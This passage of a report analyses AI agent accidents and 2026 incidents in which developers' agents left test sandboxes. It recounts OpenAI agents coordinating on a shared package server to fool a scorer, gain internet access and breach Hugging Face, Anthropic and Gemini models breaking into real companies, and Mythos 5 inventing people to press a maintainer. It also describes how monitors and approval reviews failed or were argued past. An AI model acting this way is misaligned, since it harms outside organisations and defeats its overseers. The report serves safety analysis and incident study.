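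A deployer who switches to DeepSeek-V4-Flash to self-host may therefore lose protection that warnings and documentation cannot easily replace. Provider oversight could help most in this situation, because a second model reading the same warning might stop a command that the first issued despite it. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model, has much the same weakness, so the difference is not between open and closed models.

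Wang and colleagues also ran a newer, sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and have usable results for 63 replications. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same replications, and it no longer deleted the iCloud files. A deployer whose self-hosted model is a generation behind would have to wait for improvements like this one.

### The 30 replications that Anthropic's filter blocked

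In 30 other replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced no usable result because Anthropic's safety filter, a form of provider oversight, returned empty replies in the incident version.

Wang and colleagues do not say which 30 replications these were, and it matters whether they were accidents or attacks. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists the filter's named categories as cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, with a further category for other breaches of the usage policy. None of these categories is for accidental destruction.

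The filter most likely reacted mainly to attacks and hacking exercises. Attackers feature in 60 of the 108 replications, and a malicious installer or planted instruction resembles what a cyber classifier is trained to find, unlike a README that mentions a shared database. This is an inference, and Anthropic warns that harmless work can also set off the filter, so some of the 30 may well have been accidents that it blocked for an unrelated reason.

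The 63 usable replications are better evidence about accidents. They ran on the same hosted model, whose filter evidently didn't block them, and agents still caused harm in about one session in eight. Blocking a request also doesn't always stop the agent. Customers can set Anthropic's API to retry a declined request automatically on another Claude model, which may be less capable, and the agent then continues with that model's reply.

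### Hazards that never appear in the text

ROGUE-AI also gives a rough idea of how much a monitor could learn from the traffic alone. A judge model read 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, it found that the agent had received a tool output showing the hazard, such as a list of zero-byte files, before the damage. In the other 100 (61%), it found no such output.

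Wang and colleagues report this to explain the agents' behaviour and do not apply it to provider oversight. But a provider's monitor has access only to the same text. This implies that in about three fifths of these sessions, a monitor looking for the specific hazard would have had no evidence of it, however good the monitor was. The agent's own comments would not have helped, because they did not name the hazard before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions.

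A monitor can still stop a command without knowing exactly what is wrong. It could hold every recursive deletion until a person approves it, or detect that nobody had asked for one. That would catch some of the 100 sessions but interrupt many harmless ones. The inference also covers only two models and relies on a third to judge what counts as showing the hazard. It does suggest that a check with access to the deployer's systems has an advantage over a provider reading text, because the check can look up whether a database is live or a file has a backup.

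### The experiment that nobody has reported

ROGUE-AI's harm rates count the sessions in which harm occurred, so they cannot settle what determines its severity. In the Replit replication, the test command recreates the whole table whichever model runs it, so the environment determines the size of the loss. Where an agent deletes emails one by one, the loss would depend on when it stopped, which the published rates do not show.

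The study also varies the model but not how each model is hosted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the only open-weight model of the five, and the researchers priced its sessions at the list price for tokens, which suggests that they rented it from a host. They did not compare it with the same model on private hardware. The 2% for differences between models therefore does not estimate the effect of provider oversight.

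A direct test would run the same open-weight model in the same replications, with the same harness and permissions, under two arrangements. In one, the model's replies go straight to the harness. In the other, they first pass through a provider's classifiers and monitors, which can withhold a reply or end the session. A useful third arrangement would have the monitors only record what they would have done, to show how early they detected each accident. The controls would show how often the provider's checks interrupt harmless work.

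The experimenter would have to use a single installation of the model and switch only the oversight on and off, because the same model rented from two companies can differ in other ways. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) measured open-weight models on commercial hosts and found that the model's name is not enough to identify what a customer gets. Besides their safety software, hosts differ in how much text the model can take in and in quantisation, which means storing the parameters with less precision to save memory. Any of these differences could change how an agent behaves.

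Anthropic has published similar figures for attacks. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, prompt injection succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The model was the same in both, so the difference measures the effect of the safeguards. Equivalent figures for accidents would do much to settle how much protection the provider adds.

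The experiment need not be large. If oversight halved the 29% harm rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash without an attacker, a standard calculation shows that about 126 independent sessions under each arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting the change. Running each of the 48 replications without an attacker three times would provide 144 sessions. Sessions of the same replication tend to end the same way, so the experimenter should compare the two arrangements within each replication and preferably run more sessions. Running DeepSeek-V4-Flash through the whole collection cost Wang and colleagues about one dollar, so the hard part would be persuading a provider to lend its monitors.

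To measure severity, the experimenter would record the rows deleted, whether a backup could restore them, and the money sent. A fair comparison would use the expected loss across all sessions, including harmless ones, and how often the loss exceeds a given size. Comparing only the sessions with accidents would be misleading. If 100 sessions included ten accidents that cost 100 dollars each and ten that cost 10,000 dollars each, a monitor that stopped all the small ones would raise the average loss per accident from 5,050 dollars to 10,000, even though no session had become worse.

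If permissions determine the worst case, the largest losses should be about equal under both arrangements, and single-command accidents should do the same damage whenever the monitor lets the command through. If provider oversight also limits the damage, large losses should be rarer, and slow accidents should end sooner, with fewer emails or files lost.

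## What catalogues of accidents show about permissions in everyday use

Permissions limit the damage of accidents only if the limits hold during ordinary work. Many people install a coding agent on their own computer, keep the default settings and answer its approval requests as they appear. Catalogues of reported failures are the best evidence of what happens in this kind of use, but they contain much more about how agents got past their limits than about how much damage each failure did.

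### 290 reports of agents misusing files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. GitHub issues, where users report software problems, supplied 205 of them. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

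The researchers coded 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels while refining the category definitions. They don't report how often independent coders would agree, so small differences between categories mean little.

In the 207 incidents and attacks, agents wrongly changed files in 44% of cases, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on, to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as passwords. Agents often have good reasons to access files outside the project, since programs keep their settings in the user's home folder and installers write to shared folders.

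Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. People are probably more likely to post about a permanent loss than about damage they fixed quickly, so the unrecoverable share among all accidents is likely lower than 40%.

A report could have several causes:

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main kinds |
|---|---|---|
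| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), planted instructions (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Guardrail failure (147), rigid policy (130) |
| User review | 105 | Automatic approval (80), uninformative request (31) |

The model and harness counts add up to 386, so at least 96 of the 290 reports must involve both. In a typical case of this kind, the model chose a harmful command and the harness ran it. The harness count is higher, but it includes complaints about guardrails that blocked legitimate work, so it doesn't mean that harnesses do more harm than models.

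Most of the model failures were mistakes. One agent deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived. Another was supposed to delete only the files it had created but deleted all of the project's code. A third tried to delete a file named "~", which the shell reads as the user's home folder, and deleted that folder instead. In 28 reports, the agent had lost an instruction when the harness shortened a long conversation, as happened with Summer Yue's agent.

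### Why the guardrails failed

The six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared in spring 2026 had very different defaults:

| Harness | Built-in tools, inside the project | Built-in tools, outside it | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask before writing | Ask | About 150 | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Ask to read, refuse to write | 120 | On, can rerun outside |
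| OpenCode | Allow | Ask | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Ask before writing | Refuse | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow | None | On, can rerun outside |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask before writing | Refuse | 122 | Optional |

The harness has built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files, and it can check a file's location before each action. The shell runs programs written by other people, which those checks don't cover. In 77 reports, an agent used the shell to do something a built-in tool would have blocked, such as printing a protected file of passwords.

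The text filters that most harnesses apply to shell commands contributed to the accidents in 52 reports. These filters miss alternatives to `rm`, and they can't account for a command that has different effects in different projects. For example, `make package` runs whatever steps the project defines under that name, and one of them might delete the source code. Adding more patterns doesn't solve this. The checks on tool calls in the ROGUE-AI replications were similarly weak when the harmful action changed form.

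A sandbox restricts what a command can do, so it works however the command is written. In 41 reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work, for example because it blocked test suites, software builds or access to the graphics processor. When a command is blocked, several harnesses offer to run it again outside the sandbox, and a user who sees that offer repeatedly may turn the sandbox off. Users also turn off other protections. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

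Approval requests depend on the user's attention, and a session can produce hundreds of them. In 80 reports, users had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31, the request didn't give them enough information to decide. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it requested approval for a script with error checks and a search, and offered not to ask again about commands starting with `sed -i`. Accepting the offer would have approved that kind of edit to any file. A Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" during a software installation, and the agent deleted documents, downloads and desktop files.

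These failures can also cause one another, so the sandbox and the human check are not independent safeguards. A strict sandbox produces more approval requests, and a user who tires of them and switches to automatic approval removes both safeguards.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, found similar problems beyond coding when they classified 695 incidents from two public databases, involving systems ranging from chatbots to agents that act largely alone. They argue that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how someone has set up the agent, not just on the model. For example, when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it bought a dozen for about $31 with his stored card. If it had been allowed to search but not pay, it would have returned a list of eggs instead of buying them.

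They also point out that the one action that matters can lack an approval step, or that the agent can inherit someone else's approval. In their account of the Kiro outage, the agent took over an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the usual two-person sign-off.

### Recovery with the same permissions

A deployer can reduce the damage without taking any access away from the agent. Suppose a project represents 400 hours of work at 50 dollars an hour, and the agent deletes all of it. Without a copy, the loss is 20,000 dollars. With a safe copy made $\tau$ working hours earlier, the loss is

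$$L = v\tau + c,$$

where $v$ is the value of an hour's work and $c$ is the cost of restoring the copy. If the last backup is eight working hours old and restoring it takes two hours, the loss is $50\times8+100=500$ dollars. The agent can still run the same deletion, but the deployer has reduced the loss by 97.5%.

The copy has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it, unlike the PocketOS backups, which were on the same volume as the data. Git, which programmers often rely on to record earlier versions of a project, keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project. It doesn't protect files outside the project or changes the user hasn't saved to Git. In one report, an agent ran a delete command in the wrong folder and destroyed the history along with more than 76 saved changes that existed nowhere else.

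A backup copy must also last until someone notices the damage. In the reports that recorded whether and when users noticed, 83% noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% remained unaware. If a company keeps each daily backup for a week and discovers after ten days that an agent has been corrupting a file, every remaining backup may contain the corrupted version.

Restoring files can't reverse some kinds of harm. If a password leaks, a company can replace it but can't take back what somebody has already read with it. Backing up the $20,000 project therefore won't lower reachable harm if the agent can also leak customer records worth $1 million.

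### The YoloFS tests

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem for agents (a filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files). The name comes from "YOLO mode", programmers' term for letting an agent act without approval. YoloFS holds the agent's changes in a separate area, a technique called staging. The agent can work with the changed files as usual, but the originals stay unchanged until the user accepts the changes, and the agent can't accept them itself.

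After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Since restoring a file can't undo a leak, YoloFS can also pause an attempt to open a sensitive file and ask the user. The user's answer applies to that file whichever command the agent uses, unlike a filter based on the text of commands.

The researchers tested this on 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. The researchers used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gave it no extra instruction to look for destructive changes. In some projects the agent could read the script beforehand, but in three it had only a compiled program.

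Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of 11 tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and restored the files in 8 of the 11. In the other three, it treated the changes as a normal part of the job, such as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. Those original files were still safe because the user had not yet accepted the changes.

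Codex asked the user in all 11 tasks because its sandbox had blocked the command. Its request showed the command but not the hidden damage, so Zhong and colleagues didn't count the request as preventing harm.

The 8 successes came from projects of only 10 to 41 lines of code, where two missing files are easy to spot. A real build can change thousands of files, and the agent might miss the few that matter. Staging is more dependable because it doesn't require the agent to recognise its mistake. However, the user must still reject the damage at the end, and the tests did not measure how well people do that. A user who approves commands without reading them might also accept a long list of changes without reading it.

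YoloFS did not interfere with routine work. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and the average number of user interactions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. That count includes permission requests during the task but not the final review, so users may save less time than it suggests. Codex also averaged 0.4 interactions and completed every task. In a larger speed test that included building the Linux kernel, YoloFS added about 3.5 seconds, mostly to save more than 100,000 files at the end.

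YoloFS works on files, not on remote databases or cloud services, so it could not have undone the PocketOS or Replit deletions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that other systems could use the same ideas. Railway's 48-hour delay is a simple version of them for cloud storage. All of these safeguards would work equally well with a self-hosted model.

### Autonomy and harm in the Agent Incident Registry

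Kumar and colleagues cover a wider range of events in the Agent Incident Registry, including attacks and flaws that researchers found before anyone was hurt. They searched 17 kinds of source and had 487 records after merging duplicate reports. A second person checked every label but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

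The registry includes 92 safety failures without an adversary, 87 of which caused real harm. Its published counts imply that a generative AI agent acted in 38 of the 92, and that 34 of those 38 caused real harm. Of the other 54, 44 involved physical machines with other kinds of AI, and in ten the AI itself did not act.

Among all 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share with real harm rises with autonomy, from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. It would be easy to conclude that giving agents more independence makes harm more likely. But the records for each level come from different kinds of event. In the table below, "events in use" combines safety failures with attacks and attempted attacks outside research:

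| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | Events in use | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 (8%) |
| Acts after approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 52 (31%) | 40 (24%) |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 33 (56%) | 32 (54%) |

Nearly all the other records are flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated without causing harm. The share of records with real harm therefore rises mainly because the share of events in use rises. Among events in use, the share with harm does not rise steadily. Harm occurred in six of seven records for assistants, both records for agents that needed approval, 77% of those for semi-autonomous agents and 91% of those for fully autonomous ones.

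Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment by calculating what each autonomy level's share would be if it had the same mix of events as the whole registry. For autonomy level $a$, the adjusted share is

$$H_a=\sum_c w_c h_{a,c},$$

where $w_c$ is the proportion of the registry's records in class $c$, and $h_{a,c}$ is the share with real harm at that level within the class. Across the whole registry, the adjusted shares are 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so most of the apparent rise disappears.

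This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. Nobody knows how many sessions ran at each level, and two events in everyday use are far too few to judge agents that need approval. When a user declines a harmful command, there is usually no accident to report, so the registry includes almost no cases where approval worked.

The registry can't be used to test whether wider permissions lead to larger losses, either, because the agent's tool access is unknown in all 487 records. The sources also too often omit the agent's authority and the money lost, so Kumar and colleagues left tool privilege and financial loss out of their analysis. In 390 records, the source doesn't mention whether a safeguard worked. Guessing these values from the size of the accident would be circular, because an agent that deleted a large database would automatically count as having had broad permissions.

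*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) gives some financial figures. Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security, and the paper's category totals don't add up to its headline counts, so its examples are more useful than its statistics. In one, a coding agent kept retrying a failed step and spent 4,200 dollars in three hours, with nothing to stop it. At that rate, about 23 dollars a minute, a 100-dollar spending limit would have stopped the agent in just over four minutes.

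### Two readings of the failed limits

The reports support the claim that permissions determine how bad an accident can be. Many of the guardrails that failed left the agent able to do the forbidden thing another way, so they did not limit its permissions. In one report, a Cursor user had turned on protection against deleting files and touching files outside the project. A command with faulty quotation marks still wiped more than 350 gigabytes from a drive. The settings described what the agent should not do, but the operating system still let it delete the files. Running the agent under an account that could not write to most of the drive would have protected them.

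The same reports show that deployers often fail to set effective limits. They may rely on a setting that covers only some tools, or turn off a sandbox because it blocks their work. If people often misjudge what their agents can access, a second check on the agents' actions is valuable, even though narrower permissions would have worked better.

How much that check helps depends on what it reads. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction it still had. A monitor that read both the instruction and the command might have detected the conflict, but one that reads only the command `make package` would miss what a text filter misses.

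Automated monitoring also misses incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those were service failures, not necessarily agent accidents, so the figure doesn't estimate how many harmful deletions a provider would miss. It does suggest that an operator monitoring its own systems still needs reports from users.

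The catalogues offer stronger evidence for the view that permissions limit the severity of an accident than for any particular second check. They contain many examples of damage spreading as far as the user's own access allowed, but little information about accidents that a monitor stopped. They also show why a deployer should plan for recovery even after narrowing permissions, since the agent may still have access through a route the deployer overlooked.

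### Whether the catalogues record the host

None of these catalogues describes a field for who hosted the model. Zhong and colleagues group reports by harness, while Kumar and colleagues record the vendor, among other things. The vendor's name doesn't show who hosted the model, because a deployer can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on private hardware or rent it from another company.

The harness is a rough guide to whether a company hosted the model. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and Copilot account for 255 of the 290 filesystem reports, and people normally use these products with hosted models, so a provider could probably have inspected the traffic in most of these cases. Hosting alone didn't prevent the failures, but we can't tell from the reports how many others a provider stopped. The reports also end in March 2026, six months before OpenAI introduced its monitor for customers'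 use of Astra.

Adding the host to each record would help only if researchers also knew how many sessions ran under each arrangement. Suppose self-hosted agents accounted for 10% of reported accidents but only 5% of sessions. Their reported accident rate would be about 2.1 times that of hosted agents:

$$\frac{0.10/0.05}{0.90/0.95}\approx2.1.$$

If they accounted for 20% of sessions, the same reports would imply an accident rate less than half that of hosted agents. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if the two groups had similar models, tasks and permissions, and if accidents in both were equally likely to be reported.

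Investigators also need details that public reports usually omit. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and information about the agent's tools, and share them with investigators. Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard report that includes the model's version, the agent's autonomy and its tools. They also note that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for this. Records of deletions that a provider blocked, or that the agent's limited credentials prevented, would show when limits worked, which accident reports don't.

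## What happened when AI developers' own agents got out

Accident catalogues rarely record who hosted the model, but in several incidents from 2026 the model's developer either ran the agent or had an outside tester run it. The developers had far more access to these agents' records than a provider normally has to a customer's systems, so the incidents are evidence about both permissions and provider oversight. Most happened during tests of hacking ability. To measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' models run with.

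### The Hugging Face intrusion by date

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but it could reach an internal package server that supplied the software it needed. Many agents shared one login for that server. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how agents used the server to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

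The first signs came on 8 May, when an agent in training needed online files that it could not open and tried to reach the internet through the package server. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the server to get online. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access, but the activity continued into June.

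On 26 June, agents gave themselves administrator rights on the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. It ran for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July.

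Investigators then found the break-in, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter settings and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

Within a day or so, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. On 10 July, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face logins in a public dataset and shared them. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken keys to cloud accounts and the company's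 internal messaging. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing tasks they thought were impossible. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. The attack was still an accident in the sense that no user or attacker had intended it.

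Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the decisive alert until 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the alert to the Hugging Face break-in a day later.

OpenAI therefore did not stop the intrusion. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's servers. The team was already investigating with open models. Wijk and colleagues add that many of the agents' sessions, including those of the main coordinators, had ended by the morning of 12 July.

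On 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the evaluation until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, took control of the machine running the package server, and created an administrator account. Some of the stolen keys belonged to the monitoring tool.

### OpenAI's claim about its production guardrails

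OpenAI's technical report states that the company's production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". The agents had run without the cyber classifiers, system prompts and automatic review that customers get, so OpenAI tested these safeguards afterwards. Some of the tests support the claim more strongly than others.

The classifiers flagged high-risk model output from ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking, so the classifiers would have flagged the work OpenAI had assigned as well as the attack on Hugging Face. The flags therefore don't show that the classifiers can detect an agent exceeding its task.

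OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment. In experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary, the harness and system prompt that customers get in Codex could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts used in research. A deployer could imitate the harness and instructions around a self-hosted model, but another model might not follow the instructions as well.

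The most relevant test used auto-review, a Codex mode that OpenAI recommends to customers. In this mode, a second model checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and it can block a call or ask the user. OpenAI ran auto-review on recorded sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The report doesn't give the number of sessions tested or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

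A recording can't show what the agents would have done after being blocked. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of dangerous actions and an attack needs five of them in a row. A lone agent that tries each step once succeeds with probability $0.05^5$, or about one in three million. But if 700 agents with a shared message board each try the first step, about 35 get past the reviewer, and they can share what they gained so that everyone starts from the second step. Blocking individual actions would then only slow the attack, and a flag would have to end the whole evaluation to prevent it.

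OpenAI makes a stronger claim about its newer monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning. It says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but doesn't describe how it tested this. A day would have been plenty of time to stop the evaluation, but staff had two weeks after the alert on 27 June and let the agents continue. OpenAI's newer rule, which makes a pause the default for the most serious alerts, may therefore matter as much as the better monitor. Wijk and colleagues did not check these claims because confirming OpenAI's report was outside the scope of their investigation.

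### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test sessions on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems while looking for secret information hidden as part of an exercise.

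The agents did not have to break out of their test environments, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside security company that built the environments, had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation. The models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

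Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's later assessment, it also deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, published a malicious package in a public software library. The library's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

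In the remaining case from the first review, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise. But when Anthropic reran the session from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time only by luck.

Anthropic at first missed a fourth case because its search left out some sessions that had internet access. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task and then broken into outside systems. Bouke quotes Anthropic's finding that a misconfiguration stopped the abort command from working and that the model tried to give up seven more times. A working abort command might have prevented the accident without any change to the model or its network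 access. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic said that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. It later found in tests that the cyber classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents, but the classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked only two. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

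Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning included an argument that the internet it was using was simulated, and the monitor accepted it. The agent and its monitor were not independent, just as the two language-model judges were not when they tended to miss the same actions. A monitor that checked the network connection instead of the reasoning would not have had this weakness.

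Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a live monitor that took an hour to react could have prevented much of the harm.

### One faulty test, several companies' models

The problem also affected customers other than Anthropic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces much of the trouble to one scenario in which its engineers invented a company name without noticing that it matched a real web domain. The environment also had unintended internet access. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July and that the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last.

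Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during Irregular's tests in May. According to Raftari, it guessed a password in one case and used credentials that others had left in public in the other two. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after it had gained access. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) adds that Google had seen no need to disclose the incidents publicly.

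Gemini and Opus 4.7 were both given a fictional target that shared a real company's name, apparently in the same scenario. Opus 4.7 took data, while Gemini reportedly stopped once it was inside. If this is right, the same mistake in the environment exposed the same company to both models, and the damage differed because the models behaved differently. The comparison is based on very few sessions, and Google has not published the logs or named the version of Gemini, so outsiders can't tell why it stopped.

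Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It had trouble detecting them through monitoring because the logs were full of hacking that was part of the tests. A provider monitoring an accounting agent would find such incidents more easily, since any attempt to break into another company would stand out.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

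The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident in July. AISI had given its agents internet access to download tools, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

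The published counts allow a rough comparison of models with the same access:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unapproved actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The difference between the models is large, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits.

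On 28 July, AISI's own security monitoring detected data leaving through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The unapproved activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed it.

### The Medicare portal and Kimi K3

An OpenAI agent entered the Australian Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, during another evaluation. Bouke's chronology shows that OpenAI detected this on 11 August, 54 days later, and that the public learned of it on 24 September. The delay matters even if the agent needed no login, as Martin's report suggests, because OpenAI hosted the model and still did not notice during that time that the agent had reached a government system.

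Bouke's audit records that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached outside systems during a benchmark because of a misconfiguration, although it could have completed its task within the rules. If K3's weights are open and the testers ran them on their own hardware, this would be a rare documented accident with a self-hosted model. But Bouke's table doesn't record who hosted the model or whether its weights are open, so the case can't be used to compare self-hosting with a provider's service.

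### Bouke's audit of 22 incidents

Bouke examined 22 incidents that developers, testers or other primary sources had documented between January 2025 and September 2026. In 20 of them, the agent produced an effect outside its approved scope. The other two were experiments whose designers had kept any effect inside the sandbox.

Bouke counts 19 incidents in which an environment meant to be isolated had open network access. The count should be slightly lower, because it includes AISI's test, where the internet access was deliberate. Open network access was still by far the most common weakness. Seven of the incidents involved several agents, and in all seven the agents communicated through a shared channel that nobody had set up for that purpose.

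Bouke notes that the reports don't include a count of blocked attempts, so 20 out of 22 is not the failure rate of sandboxes.

### How long the agents went unnoticed

The developers generally had records of what their agents were doing, but most of them took weeks or months to notice a problem:

| Case | When the agent acted | When the developer or tester learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
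| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 8 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | April | 24 July | 3 months |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | January | August | 7 months |
| Google, Gemini | May | Late July | 2 to 3 months |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days |

The later discoveries were also linked. Hugging Face's announcement helped OpenAI identify its own agents, and OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic notified Irregular a few days before Google learned about Gemini. Without Hugging Face's own detection, some of these cases might have stayed hidden longer.

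The people and systems that the agents reached often limited the damage. Hugging Face shut the agents out, the software library removed the malicious package, and the project maintainer rejected the malicious code. These safeguards depended neither on the agent's permissions inside its sandbox nor on the company hosting the model. But a deployer can't count on them. When Anthropic contacted two of the organisations whose systems its models had entered, neither had noticed the intrusion.

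### Agents that enlarge their own access

People who think permissions determine the worst case can point to the Anthropic and Google incidents. Without an internet connection, none of those agents could have reached a real company. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

OpenAI's case is harder to explain for people who think an agent's permissions limit the damage. OpenAI had given its agents no direct internet access, but they created their own. They began with a sandbox and a shared login for a package server. They then gained administrator rights and a route to the internet, followed by logins that strangers had left online, and finally keys to Hugging Face's systems. A list of the permissions OpenAI had granted would not have included another company's servers.

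The earlier calculation of reachable access therefore needs to include the model. If $m$ is the model, then

$$P_{k+1}=P_k\cup \mathrm{Obtainable}_m(P_k).$$

A weak model might gain no permissions beyond those it starts with, but a stronger one may find an unknown flaw and use the access it gains to find another. Upgrading the model can therefore increase the harm an agent could do, even if the deployer changes no settings.

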